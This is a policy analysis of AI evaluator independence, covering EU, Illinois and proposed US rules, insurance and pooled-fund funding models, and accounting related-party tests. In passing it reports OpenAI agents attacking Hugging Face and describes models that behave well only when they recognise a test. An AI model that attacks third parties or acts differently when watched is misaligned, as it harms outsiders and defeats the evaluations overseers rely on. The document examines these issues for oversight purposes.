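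Investigators could reconstruct what happened at Enron because its transactions left records, and because bankruptcy, Congress and the courts forced their disclosure. AI developers also keep detailed records, and METR and Redwood Research used OpenAI's to study the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose to give them access, after an attack on another company that it could hardly ignore. If an evaluator is too lenient and no visible harm follows, outsiders may never have a reason to check the evaluation against the developer's records, or the legal power to do so.

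## Laws and proposals on who may evaluate and who pays

By December 2026, the European Union and Illinois had adopted binding rules on outside checks of AI developers, and a bill in the US Congress would go further. Most of these rules let the developer choose and pay its evaluator. Other proposals would give those decisions to an insurer, an industry fund or a public body.

### The EU's test for platform auditors

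One of the EU's more detailed independence tests is in a law about online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest platforms and search engines, such as YouTube and Google Search, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They choose the auditor, which must have no conflict of interest with the platform or with any company connected to it. Article 37 also sets three specific limits:

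- Other work: the auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it began, and must promise to sell none in the 12 months after it ends.
- Tenure: the auditor may not have audited the platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Fees: the fee may not depend on the result.

An auditor that advised a platform on its child-safety filters until June 2026 therefore could not start auditing those filters before June 2027. The ban on later work stops the platform from rewarding a mild report with a consulting contract. But after its first audit, the auditor can still hope to be hired for up to nine more, since audits are yearly and the limit is ten years.

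Article 37's general ban on conflicts of interest matters as much as its specific limits. If the EU applied the article to AI evaluation, the limit on other work might miss much of Accenture's business with Anthropic, because helping clients adopt Claude is not a service to Anthropic. The general ban would probably cover that work.

### The EU's rules for AI models

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. If they could not find one, they must allow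 for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer makes the first judgement on whether either exception applies.

The code also commits signatories to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release. Free access therefore depends less on the developer's goodwill, although the developer still has a say in who gets it.

The EU is still deciding who qualifies as an evaluator. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Commission's AI Office has proposed scoring them on their qualifications and independence. It discussed the proposal in July with experts from 19 organisations,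 who suggested ways to score financial and management independence.

An independence score can distinguish between an evaluator that earns 4% of its income from a developer and one that earns 50%, which a yes-or-no test cannot. But the AI Office should keep the independence and competence scores separate. If it added them together, a highly competent evaluator owned by the developer might outrank a competent one with no ties.

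The rules on the Commission's own evaluations are further along. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which sets out how the Commission selects these experts and how developers must give access, came into force on 10 August 2026. The draft included criteria for the experts' independence and an open selection procedure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The draft also let the Commission request a model's source code and weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves).

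Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can then evaluate a model under Article 92.

Embedded evaluation is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. Its open questions include whether embedded evaluators need cooling-off periods and rotation, when a developer may redact their reports, and who should grade them.

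### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could apparently comply by reporting that.

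Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500m must hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

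The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety, and the audit report must list the auditor's staff and any conflicts of interest they have.

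This test would bar Scale AI from auditing Meta, which owns 49% of it, and Promptfoo from auditing OpenAI. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is more lenient because it lets an evaluator disclose a non-controlling shareholding. Other ties are harder to classify because the Illinois law does not define "financial interest". Accenture earns money when companies adopt Claude, but that may not amount to an interest in Anthropic. The test also does not mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether an auditor would pass if its parent company owned shares in the developer.

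The law evidently allows ordinary fees, and it sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer. A laboratory that earned 90% of its income from the company it audited would probably qualify. The test also includes no cooling-off period, limit on tenure or ban on consulting. The law requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, which might supply some of these rules, but nobody has yet settled which standards apply to a frontier AI audit.

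The audit mainly covers whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework. However, the same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor arguably has to examine the developer's public safety claims too.

Auditors are entitled to unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials request the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version, so they would have to take the developer's reasons for the redactions largely on trust unless they could get the full report by another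 legal route.

### Five proposals compared

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract. Five kinds of proposal would change at least part of this arrangement. Their supporters have not settled every detail, so some entries in this table are inferred from the proposal's design.

| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? | Main tie that remains |
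|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The developer; the government can also revoke the licence | Hope of repeat business |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer wants to keep the developer as a customer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Developers supply the budget and control access |
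| Assignment by a public body | The public body | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The public body | The government may want the developer to succeed |
| Overseer of auditors | The developer | The developer | The developer; the overseer can also withdraw accreditation | Hope of repeat business |

### Licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, repeats the Illinois independence test almost verbatim for large developers. It adds a stricter system for the largest, those with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of spending on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which is harder than judging whether a company followed its own framework.

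An IVO would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". A competitor's shareholding would therefore matter as well as the developer's own, so Goodfire might have to explain Anthropic's investment before it could assess OpenAI. Read strictly, the phrase would also exclude a verifier that depended on fees from AI developers, although the bill has developers hire the verifiers. The Department of Commerce would have to settle how the phrase applies in its regulations on conflicts of interest and funding.

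The bill has several safeguards that Illinois lacks. A verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften a report before officials see it. Officials could read the unredacted version and review redactions that seemed too broad. They could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. In Gujarat, surprise re-measurement was part of a reform that cut false pollution reports by about 80%. The extra assessment would be a similar check if officials used a different verifier for it, which the bill does not require.

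*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects that under most of these plans developers would select and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to relax their standards. Licensing may keep out the worst verifiers, but a developer could still look for the most lenient of those that remain. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers contains no rule on dismissing them, so a developer could apparently replace a verifier after a harsh report unless the regulations added such a rule.

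The bill deters lenient reports mainly through the threat that a verifier will lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. Whether this works depends on how often inadequate safeguards are discovered. Suppose a strict report would cost a verifier a $20m contract, while a lenient one might cost it a licence worth $200m. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected cost of leniency is only $4m. The chance would have to exceed 10% for strictness to make financial sense. Frequent reassessments could raise it above 10%, but waiting for a catastrophe to expose the mistake probably would not.

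A verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection of this kind, few organisations might accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new Democratic majorities will do about AI, and that states may move faster.

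Several states have considered verifiers. AI Frontiers reports that a California bill, SB 813, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation, but it failed in 2026. Virginia has told a commission to study the idea. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot programme in which its consumer-protection department can approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. This legal benefit gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes a certificate from a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

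### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that governments cannot keep up with AI. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments set the safety outcomes and a competitive market of expert organisations check whether developers achieve them. These organisations can hire specialists and can change their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. Developers may also share more with an evaluator they trust to keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

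These are good reasons to use private experts, but most of them do not require the developer to choose the expert. A government could license the same specialists, let them update their tests just as quickly, and assign one to each developer. Competition for developers' business, which is supposed to improve the experts' work, may instead favor quick, easy approvals, because developers may value those more than thorough tests.

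Security is the strongest reason to give the developer some choice. A developer could reasonably refuse an evaluator that had recently leaked a client's data, or one in which a competitor held shares. The public body could name three candidates and let the developer reject one if it gave the body its reasons. This would give the developer some protection against an unsafe evaluator without letting it search the whole market for a lenient one.

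### Insurance

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to look for problems before covering the developer. It could employ its own evaluators or hire outside ones, and charge higher premiums to developers with weak safeguards.

The Institute for Law and AI gives fire insurance as an example of how insurance can help people other than the customer. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the owner gets nothing for that. An insurer that covers the whole street does benefit, so it has more reason than any single owner to encourage fire safety. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might want all of them to adopt a safeguard that one had found useful.

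The argument is weakest for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has promised to pay or than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50bn of damage, and the policy pays at most $1bn. The expected damage is $50m a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1m. The insurer would have little financial reason to insist on a safeguard that cost $10m a year, even one that eliminated the risk. A higher limit would help, if any insurer were willing to offer it.

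Insurers also need others to assess how safe a model is. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see how the companies they insure govern their AI systems, or whether the risk controls those companies describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Tech Policy Press, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

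Most of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI. A frontier developer could show an insurer much more, especially if the law required it to be insured to operate. But the developer could still choose a less demanding insurer. That insurer, unlike a lenient auditor, would risk its own money, but it might collect premiums for many years before a rare disaster showed that it had charged too little.

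An insurer whose evaluators found a dangerous weakness might also raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy without telling anyone else why. Compulsory insurance would therefore need to include a duty to report serious findings if the public is to use them as evidence about a model.

### A pooled fund or a public body

A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund, to which developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this would have been roughly $10m to $50m a year for each leading company. The fund, not the companies, would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

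If developers paid into a shared fund, no single developer could decide an evaluator's fee or contract. Five developers paying $30m each would give the fund $150m a year. If one left in protest at an evaluator's work, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget, and the loss would be spread across all the evaluators. Evaluators would still have reason to avoid offending the industry as a whole, particularly if contributions were voluntary.

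The fund would also have no power over evaluators' access to models unless developers agreed to give it some. Even if it chose a highly qualified evaluator and paid the full cost, a developer could still refuse to show that evaluator an internal model.

A public body with legal powers could compel access as well as choose the evaluator. The nearest existing example is Article 92 of the AI Act, under which the Commission can appoint the experts and a developer that refuses them access risks a fine. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office. Developers need not pay for this work directly, but they could fund it through a levy. The largest online platforms already pay the EU a yearly fee for their supervision.

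Having a public body assign evaluators is the closest of these proposals to the Gujarat reform, but it would not remove every tie. An expert whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a developer may hope to be an embedded evaluator there the next year. Governments also have interests. A government that relies on a company's models for defence, or hopes the company will become a national success, may prefer not to hear that the models are unsafe. Publishing the reasons for each appointment and keeping ministers out of the choice would reduce this danger.

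The shortage of evaluators also limits how far any public body can rely on random selection. If only three evaluators could assess a model's biological risks and one had advised the developer that year, the body would have two to draw from. In a specialised field, every qualified evaluator may have a conflict of interest, and the body would have to choose between one of them and someone less experienced.

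### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

Such an overseer could check an AI evaluation even after the developer had withdrawn the model, because it could read the evaluator's records. It might find that an evaluator had run 50 tests and reported only the 30 that went well. It would be less likely to catch an evaluator that designed easy tests and reported all the results honestly, unless its inspectors had the expertise to recognise that the tests were easy. The developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, so the overseer would work better alongside one of the other proposals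 than alone.

The paper also recommends requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and imposing a cooling-off period on anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. It recommends standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Auditors could also change the scope of their work when problems emerged, which would have helped METR when OpenAI limited its gpt-oss review.

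Brundage and colleagues call for "urgently" exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. But none of the paper's eight recommended next steps would change who pays for an audit. The closest would have AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of the auditors' work.

The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on trust and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could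 rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

These levels don't measure independence. An auditor with no ties to a developer may still have to accept the developer's account of how it trained a model. An affiliate may have seen all the records but have good reason to play down what they contain. A reader of an audit would therefore need both its assurance level and a list of the auditor's ties.

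Some of the people who wrote these recommendations could benefit from them. The paper's 48 authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR, SaferAI and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which might get more work if audits became compulsory. According to Fortune (2026), the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom also fund AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote such audits. AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they are not executives. METR refuses such donations, but Brundage argues that these donors know where the problems are and want more accountability.

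## Which arm's-length rules carry over to AI evaluation and which do not

The independence test in the Illinois law and much of what the FRONTIER Act would add resemble the auditors' rules. Lawmakers have borrowed less from the rules for dealings between connected companies, although evaluators use some of those rules' terms. Apollo Research, for example, asks developers for "fair market value". Ten of these rules and assumptions bear on AI evaluation. Four apply almost unchanged, two apply only with a wider scope, and four fail because they rely on features of an ordinary sale that an evaluation lacks.

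### Rules that carry over

The duty to disclose related parties carries over to AI evaluation. Companies disclose these parties so that readers of their accounts can allow for the connection. Readers of OpenAI's FrontierMath score in December 2024 needed to do the same but could not, because only a line of thanks in a research paper hinted that OpenAI had sponsored the benchmark. Accounting rules put the duty on the company that publishes the accounts, while AEF-1 puts it on the evaluator. In AI, the developer and the evaluator should share it, because most readers see a result in the developer's announcement or system card, and the developer may know things that the evaluator's staff do not, such as when it first considered buying the evaluator.

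A company may describe a deal as arm's length only if it can substantiate the description. AI developers use the word "independent" more freely. In describing its safety testing, Anthropic lists METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as "independent organizations". To substantiate that description of METR, Anthropic could cite the absence of fees and shareholdings, but it would also have to mention the free tokens METR receives and, for reviews under the older terms, Anthropic's right to veto publication. The British institute is a government body, but it has supported METR, so the two are not wholly independent of each other.

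Accounting standards let a company claim that a related-party transaction was on arm's-length terms only if it can substantiate the claim. This rule may be easier to follow in AI than in accounting, because a developer that calls an evaluator independent already has most of the facts it needs to support the claim: what it paid the evaluator, what stake it owns in the evaluator, and what it could remove from the report. If the developer published those facts, readers could largely judge the evaluator's independence for themselves.

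The third rule is that people without a stake should approve the deal. If a director's brother wants to sell the company office furniture, colleagues who gain nothing from the sale should make the decision. The eCFR text of Item 404 lists what a company might disclose about its approval procedure: which deals need review, what standard the reviewers apply, who they are and whether the policy is in writing. A procedure like this would suit Anthropic's choice of Accenture, since anyone at Anthropic who depends on Accenture to sell Claude has a reason to favour it.

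"Without a stake" has to mean something different for AI evaluations. The ordinary test for a disinterested director would accept one with a fortune in the company's shares. She is a good judge of the furniture deal, because an inflated price would cost her money, but a poor judge of who should evaluate the company's AI models, because a harsh report could cost her far more.

Anthropic does have a body that might pass a stricter test, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation, describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested trustees" who can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees could themselves approve the choice and dismissal of evaluators, which would be a stronger safeguard than leaving this to the directors they elect, because the directors may own shares. However, Mowshowitz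 argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust would therefore need technical advice and a guarantee that nobody could overrule its decisions about evaluators.

Unconnected businesses normally agree on the work and the price before either knows how the work will turn out, while connected ones can change the terms afterwards to suit the group. FrontierMath shows the value of written terms. Epoch AI's contract protected its right to publish its lower score for o3, but OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, so outsiders have no written terms to check OpenAI's conduct against.

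Written terms carry over as long as they bind the developer more tightly than the evaluator. A contract can fix access, payment, redaction and the publication date while leaving the evaluator free to investigate unexpected results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria rather than only validate those a company has picked. They would also give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, which is compatible with fixed terms if the company cannot renegotiate the terms after seeing a draft.

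Securities law offers a possible model for the redaction clause. A company that files a contract with the SEC may redact only immaterial information that it treats as private or confidential (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study would have failed a test like this, because they removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But the company makes the first judgement about what is material, so the test is less strict than it sounds. Anthropic's filed contracts, for example, leave out the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends.

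### Rules that need a wider scope

The accounting definition of a related party excludes mere economic dependence, so it misses most of the evaluators that developers fund. Apollo Research, Epoch AI, Faculty, Goodfire, METR, Promptfoo, SaferAI, Scale AI, SecureBio and Transluce all evaluate AI models or their developers, or make tools for doing so. Judging by their published ties to the developers they evaluate, the definition plainly covers only one of these ten, Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns. It probably also covers Scale AI, because of Meta's influence there.

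The American definition of a related party, which applies to Anthropic's accounts, is more promising. According to Deloitte's *Related-Party Transactions*, it includes parties with enough influence to keep one side of a deal from "fully pursuing its own separate interests". An evaluator's separate interest is to publish what it finds. Anthropic's former veto could have kept METR from doing that, but an accountant probably wouldn't treat a publication clause as influence over METR's management.

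A definition of related parties for AI evaluation could also include anyone who can block an evaluator's report, withdraw access that the evaluator cannot get elsewhere, or end a contract that supplies much of its income. But this would classify nearly every evaluator of unreleased models as related to the developer, so the label alone would not help readers choose between them. Disclosures would therefore have to state the kind of tie and its strength. A statement such as "The developer supplied 12% of our income and could redact this report but not veto it" would be enough.

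Materiality thresholds, which keep trivial dealings out of company reports, have a similar problem because they measure importance in money. The threshold is $120,000 under Item 404 and 15% of a firm's fees under the accountants' code of ethics. METR's November study of Anthropic counts as zero on both measures because METR charged no fee. Yet METR needed information that only Anthropic could supply, and one member of its team was in talks about a job there. The job could easily have been worth more than $120,000 to that person, but its value would not appear in the price of any evaluation.

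Thresholds carry over if they also measure what an evaluator stands to lose and how easily it could replace the loss. Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure* reports that Uyeda's alternative to raising the $120,000 threshold is "a more principles-based approach to materiality". AI evaluation could adopt METR's test for staff conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. But a principle leaves the decision to whoever has the conflict, so it would work better alongside a short list of ties that evaluators must disclose whatever their value, including employment discussions, access that nobody else can supply and any right to approve publication.

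### Item 404 and Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's prospectus for its flotation, filed in October 2026, is a good test of how much disclosure the existing rules produce. Item 404 reaches further back in a prospectus than in an annual report, covering the last full financial year, the two years before that, and everything since, including proposed deals. Anthropic therefore had to consider transactions from the start of 2023, a period that includes all its agreements with embedded evaluators.

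Few paid evaluations would fall below the rule's size threshold. The rule adds instalments together, so a one-year retainer of $15,000 a month counts as $180,000. The main obstacle to applying the rule is that a related person must have a material interest in the deal. Selling Claude does not make Accenture a related person, and having desks in Anthropic's offices does not make METR one.

Even Anthropic's largest backers may not qualify. PwC's *Section 130 Item 404* reproduces an SEC staff answer that treats 5% shareholders as covered, but the 5% refers to voting shares. Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%, according to Rijo's account of the filing, and Mowshowitz points out that Amazon and Google receive Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. If Amazon bought an evaluator and Anthropic then hired it, those shares would probably not make the contract reportable under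 Item 404. (The separate accounting rules might still require disclosure if Amazon had significant influence over Anthropic.)

A contract with an evaluator could fall under the rule if an insider had a personal interest in it. Suppose an Anthropic executive's husband ran the evaluator. The rule exempts people who only sit on the other company's board or whose combined stake in it is under 10%, but it does not exempt the company's managers, so Anthropic would have to decide whether his interest was material.

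PwC's *Section 230. Item 404* gives an SEC staff example in which a company leases property from an unconnected landlord, but an insider negotiated the lease for a commission of less than $120,000 from the landlord. Because the commission depends on the value of the lease, the insider has an interest in the whole transaction, and the company must report the transaction if that interest is material. An executive who took a finder's fee from an evaluator would be in the same position.

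Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire is a less obvious candidate for disclosure under Item 404. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, led the same funding round. If Menlo held more than 5% of Anthropic's voting shares at the time and at least 10% of Goodfire, the investment could have been reportable. The disclosure would have appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, which few readers of Goodfire's work on OpenAI would think to check. Jaan Tallinn's grants to SaferAI would fall outside Item 404 no matter how many Anthropic shares he owned, because Anthropic takes no part in them.

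So unless one of its insiders stands to gain, Anthropic can hire an evaluator without reporting the contract under Item 404. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is willing to go ahead with embedded evaluators on its own, but wants its other proposals for slowing AI development to apply across the industry. Rijo lists 14 material contracts filed with the prospectus, on matters such as severance, directors' pay, a chip lease and two office leases, and describes none of them as a contract with an evaluator.

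That isn't suspicious, because companies file the contracts that matter financially to their investors. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1bn over five years in its evaluation work with Accenture. That minimum is less than 1% of the $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. The clause on redactions costs Anthropic nothing, but it may matter most to a reader of the evaluators' findings.

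### Prices without a market

Tax authorities judge a price by what unconnected parties pay for similar work. Apollo asks for the market rate, but the obvious comparisons for its current engagement at OpenAI, which involves six people for four months, are poor. METR does not charge developers. Accenture's work for Anthropic comes with a wider partnership that could make up for a low fee. The other assessors at OpenAI are doing different work on different terms, and such contracts may keep the price secret.

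An authority could work from Apollo's costs instead. If each person cost Apollo $300,000 a year, six people for four months would cost $600,000, and a 10% margin would bring the fee to $660,000. If OpenAI had paid $3m, it would have to explain the difference. This is worth doing as a check for disguised gifts, but it would not settle whether $600,000 or $800,000 was the fair price for something that nobody else has sold.

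The assumption that a fair price makes the work reliable does not carry over to AI evaluation. Factories in Gujarat paid the going rate for audits that often reported false readings. METR charges nothing, which a tax authority would reject as a price between connected companies, yet it has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's evidence.

### A finding cannot be adjusted like a price

A tax authority can cut a hypothetical laboratory's charge from $2.0m to $1.4m without anyone repeating the laboratory's work. An arm's-length price is defined as the price unconnected parties would agree on, so the prices such parties charge each other largely determine the right answer, as well as being evidence of it.

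Suppose a laboratory owned by the developer reports that 2% of attacks get past the safeguards on the developer's new model. Five unconnected laboratories have tested other companies' models and found rates of 4% to 8%, with a median of 6%. Adjusting the 2% to the 6% median would make no sense, because the new model might really be safer than its rivals, or its true rate might be 15%. Other models' results cannot establish this model's rate, so somebody has to test its safeguards again.

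Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They propose that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. When Epoch retested o3, OpenAI had changed the model since its own test, so Epoch's lower score could not replace OpenAI's.

A second test can also repeat the first one's mistake. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that a model's potential to know it was being tested is a "significant limitation" on judging its safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an affiliate of the developer and an evaluator with no ties to it could both wrongly conclude that the model behaves well in general. Repeating the test with a more independent evaluator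 removes one source of error, but not the errors that come from the method.

Some findings rest on judgement, so a second evaluator has no measurement to repeat. To review METR's judgement about bottlenecks to Anthropic's progress, for instance, a second evaluator would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Developers could make findings easier to check by agreeing in advance to keep the tested version of a model, record the settings and show the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator. Until a developer does this, readers can put less trust in a doubtful finding but cannot replace it with a better one.

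### Outsiders bear the risk

Arm's-length bargaining protects people who can refuse a bad deal. A developer can turn down an evaluator that charges too much, and an evaluator can decline work that is too demanding. But the people most at risk from a wrong safety finding usually have no place in the negotiation. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in the summer of 2026, would ordinarily have had no say in what OpenAI's evaluators tested or published.

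In tax, the arm's-length principle also protects an outsider to the deal, the government that would otherwise lose revenue. It does so only because two companies that each want more profit will resist giving it away, so the price they agree on divides the profit in roughly the way the tax authority wants. A developer and an evaluator have no comparable reason to agree on as much testing as the public would choose.

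For example, suppose an extra $2m of testing would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous flaw by one percentage point. Missing the flaw would cost the developer and the evaluator $50m between them and everyone else $5bn. The extra testing is therefore worth $50m to everyone else but only $500,000 to the two parties, who would leave it out even if they were honest and entirely unconnected.

Developers have an interest in avoiding disasters. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage Anthropic's own business. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to want accurate findings for its own use, but a weaker reason to let the public see them.

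The prospectus also shows that the law treats investors and bystanders differently. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law obliges Anthropic to give such warnings to potential shareholders, who can then choose not to buy. People who have never bought a share or used Claude may face the same catastrophe without that choice. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that users, insurers and policymakers outside AI companies bear the consequences of AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

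### Why not use the auditors' rules alone?

All four failures of the arm's-length analogy concern prices or bargaining. Audit practice already has its own versions of disclosure, committee approval and written terms. It would be simpler to drop the analogy and borrow only from audit practice.

Auditors' independence rules are a better test of whether a finding counts as independent, because they cover four kinds of ties that the related-party rules could miss. They cover Meta's shares in Scale AI whether or not the shares carry votes, and Accenture's joint products with Anthropic whether or not either company controls the other. They also cover a fee that depends on the result, and an evaluator that reviews safeguards it helped to design.

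But the auditors' rules have gaps too. Rule 2-01 bans contingent fees but does not cap fixed ones. A developer that paid a fixed $5m for work worth $1.4m would break none of the specific bans described earlier, though a reasonable investor might still object. Comparing the fee with the evaluator's costs, or with other prices where they exist, would reveal the overpayment.

The auditors' tests also miss common ownership of evaluators, because they cover ties between an evaluator and its client. Suppose an investment firm with no ties to OpenAI owns two evaluators with different names, and both clear the same OpenAI model. Each evaluator could pass the tests, and readers would think they had two separate opinions. Under the accounting rules, the two evaluators are related parties because they belong to one group, and each would have to name its parent in its accounts.

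The two sets of rules also have different consequences when a tie is found. The auditors' rules disqualify the firm, while the related-party rules let the dealing continue but require the company to report it. The related-party approach suits evidence that is worth having but should not be presented as independent, such as Promptfoo's tests of OpenAI's models. It also suits a field with so few qualified evaluators that strict disqualification might leave nobody to do the work.

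Neither body of rules deals adequately with access. The law requires listed companies to be audited, and an auditor who cannot see enough has to say so in the opinion, which discourages companies from refusing access. Most AI developers face no such pressure yet, so evaluators need separate rules on access and publication, like those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

The table gives the verdict on each rule or assumption taken from dealings between companies.

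| Rule or assumption | Purpose in company dealings | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and disclose ties | Lets readers of the accounts allow for a connection | Yes | Readers of a safety result need the same facts, from the developer as well as the evaluator |
| Substantiate any claim of arm's length | Stops companies from using the phrase without evidence | Yes, for claims of independence | The developer already has most of the evidence |
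| Approval by people without a stake | Stops insiders from approving their own deals | Yes | Approvers must also have no stake in the developer's share price |
| Written terms before the result | Stops connected parties from rearranging a deal afterwards | Yes | Protects access and publication, if the evaluator can still follow up surprises |
| Definition of a related party | Picks out those with power over decisions | Only if widened | It excludes economic dependence and so misses most funded evaluators |
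| Materiality thresholds in money | Keep trivial dealings out of reports | Only if widened | Access and job prospects may have no price in the contract |
| Comparable prices | Show what unconnected parties would pay | No | There are few buyers, and each engagement is different |
| A fair price makes the deal acceptable | Keeps profit or value from leaking to a connected party | No | Accurate and inaccurate findings can cost the same |
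| An authority can correct the result | Restores the right taxable profit | No | Only a new test or a review of the evidence can replace a biased finding |
| Bargaining protects those affected | Each side resists terms that would hurt it | No | Most of the harm from a wrong finding falls on people outside the contract |

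## How much weight a related party's result deserves

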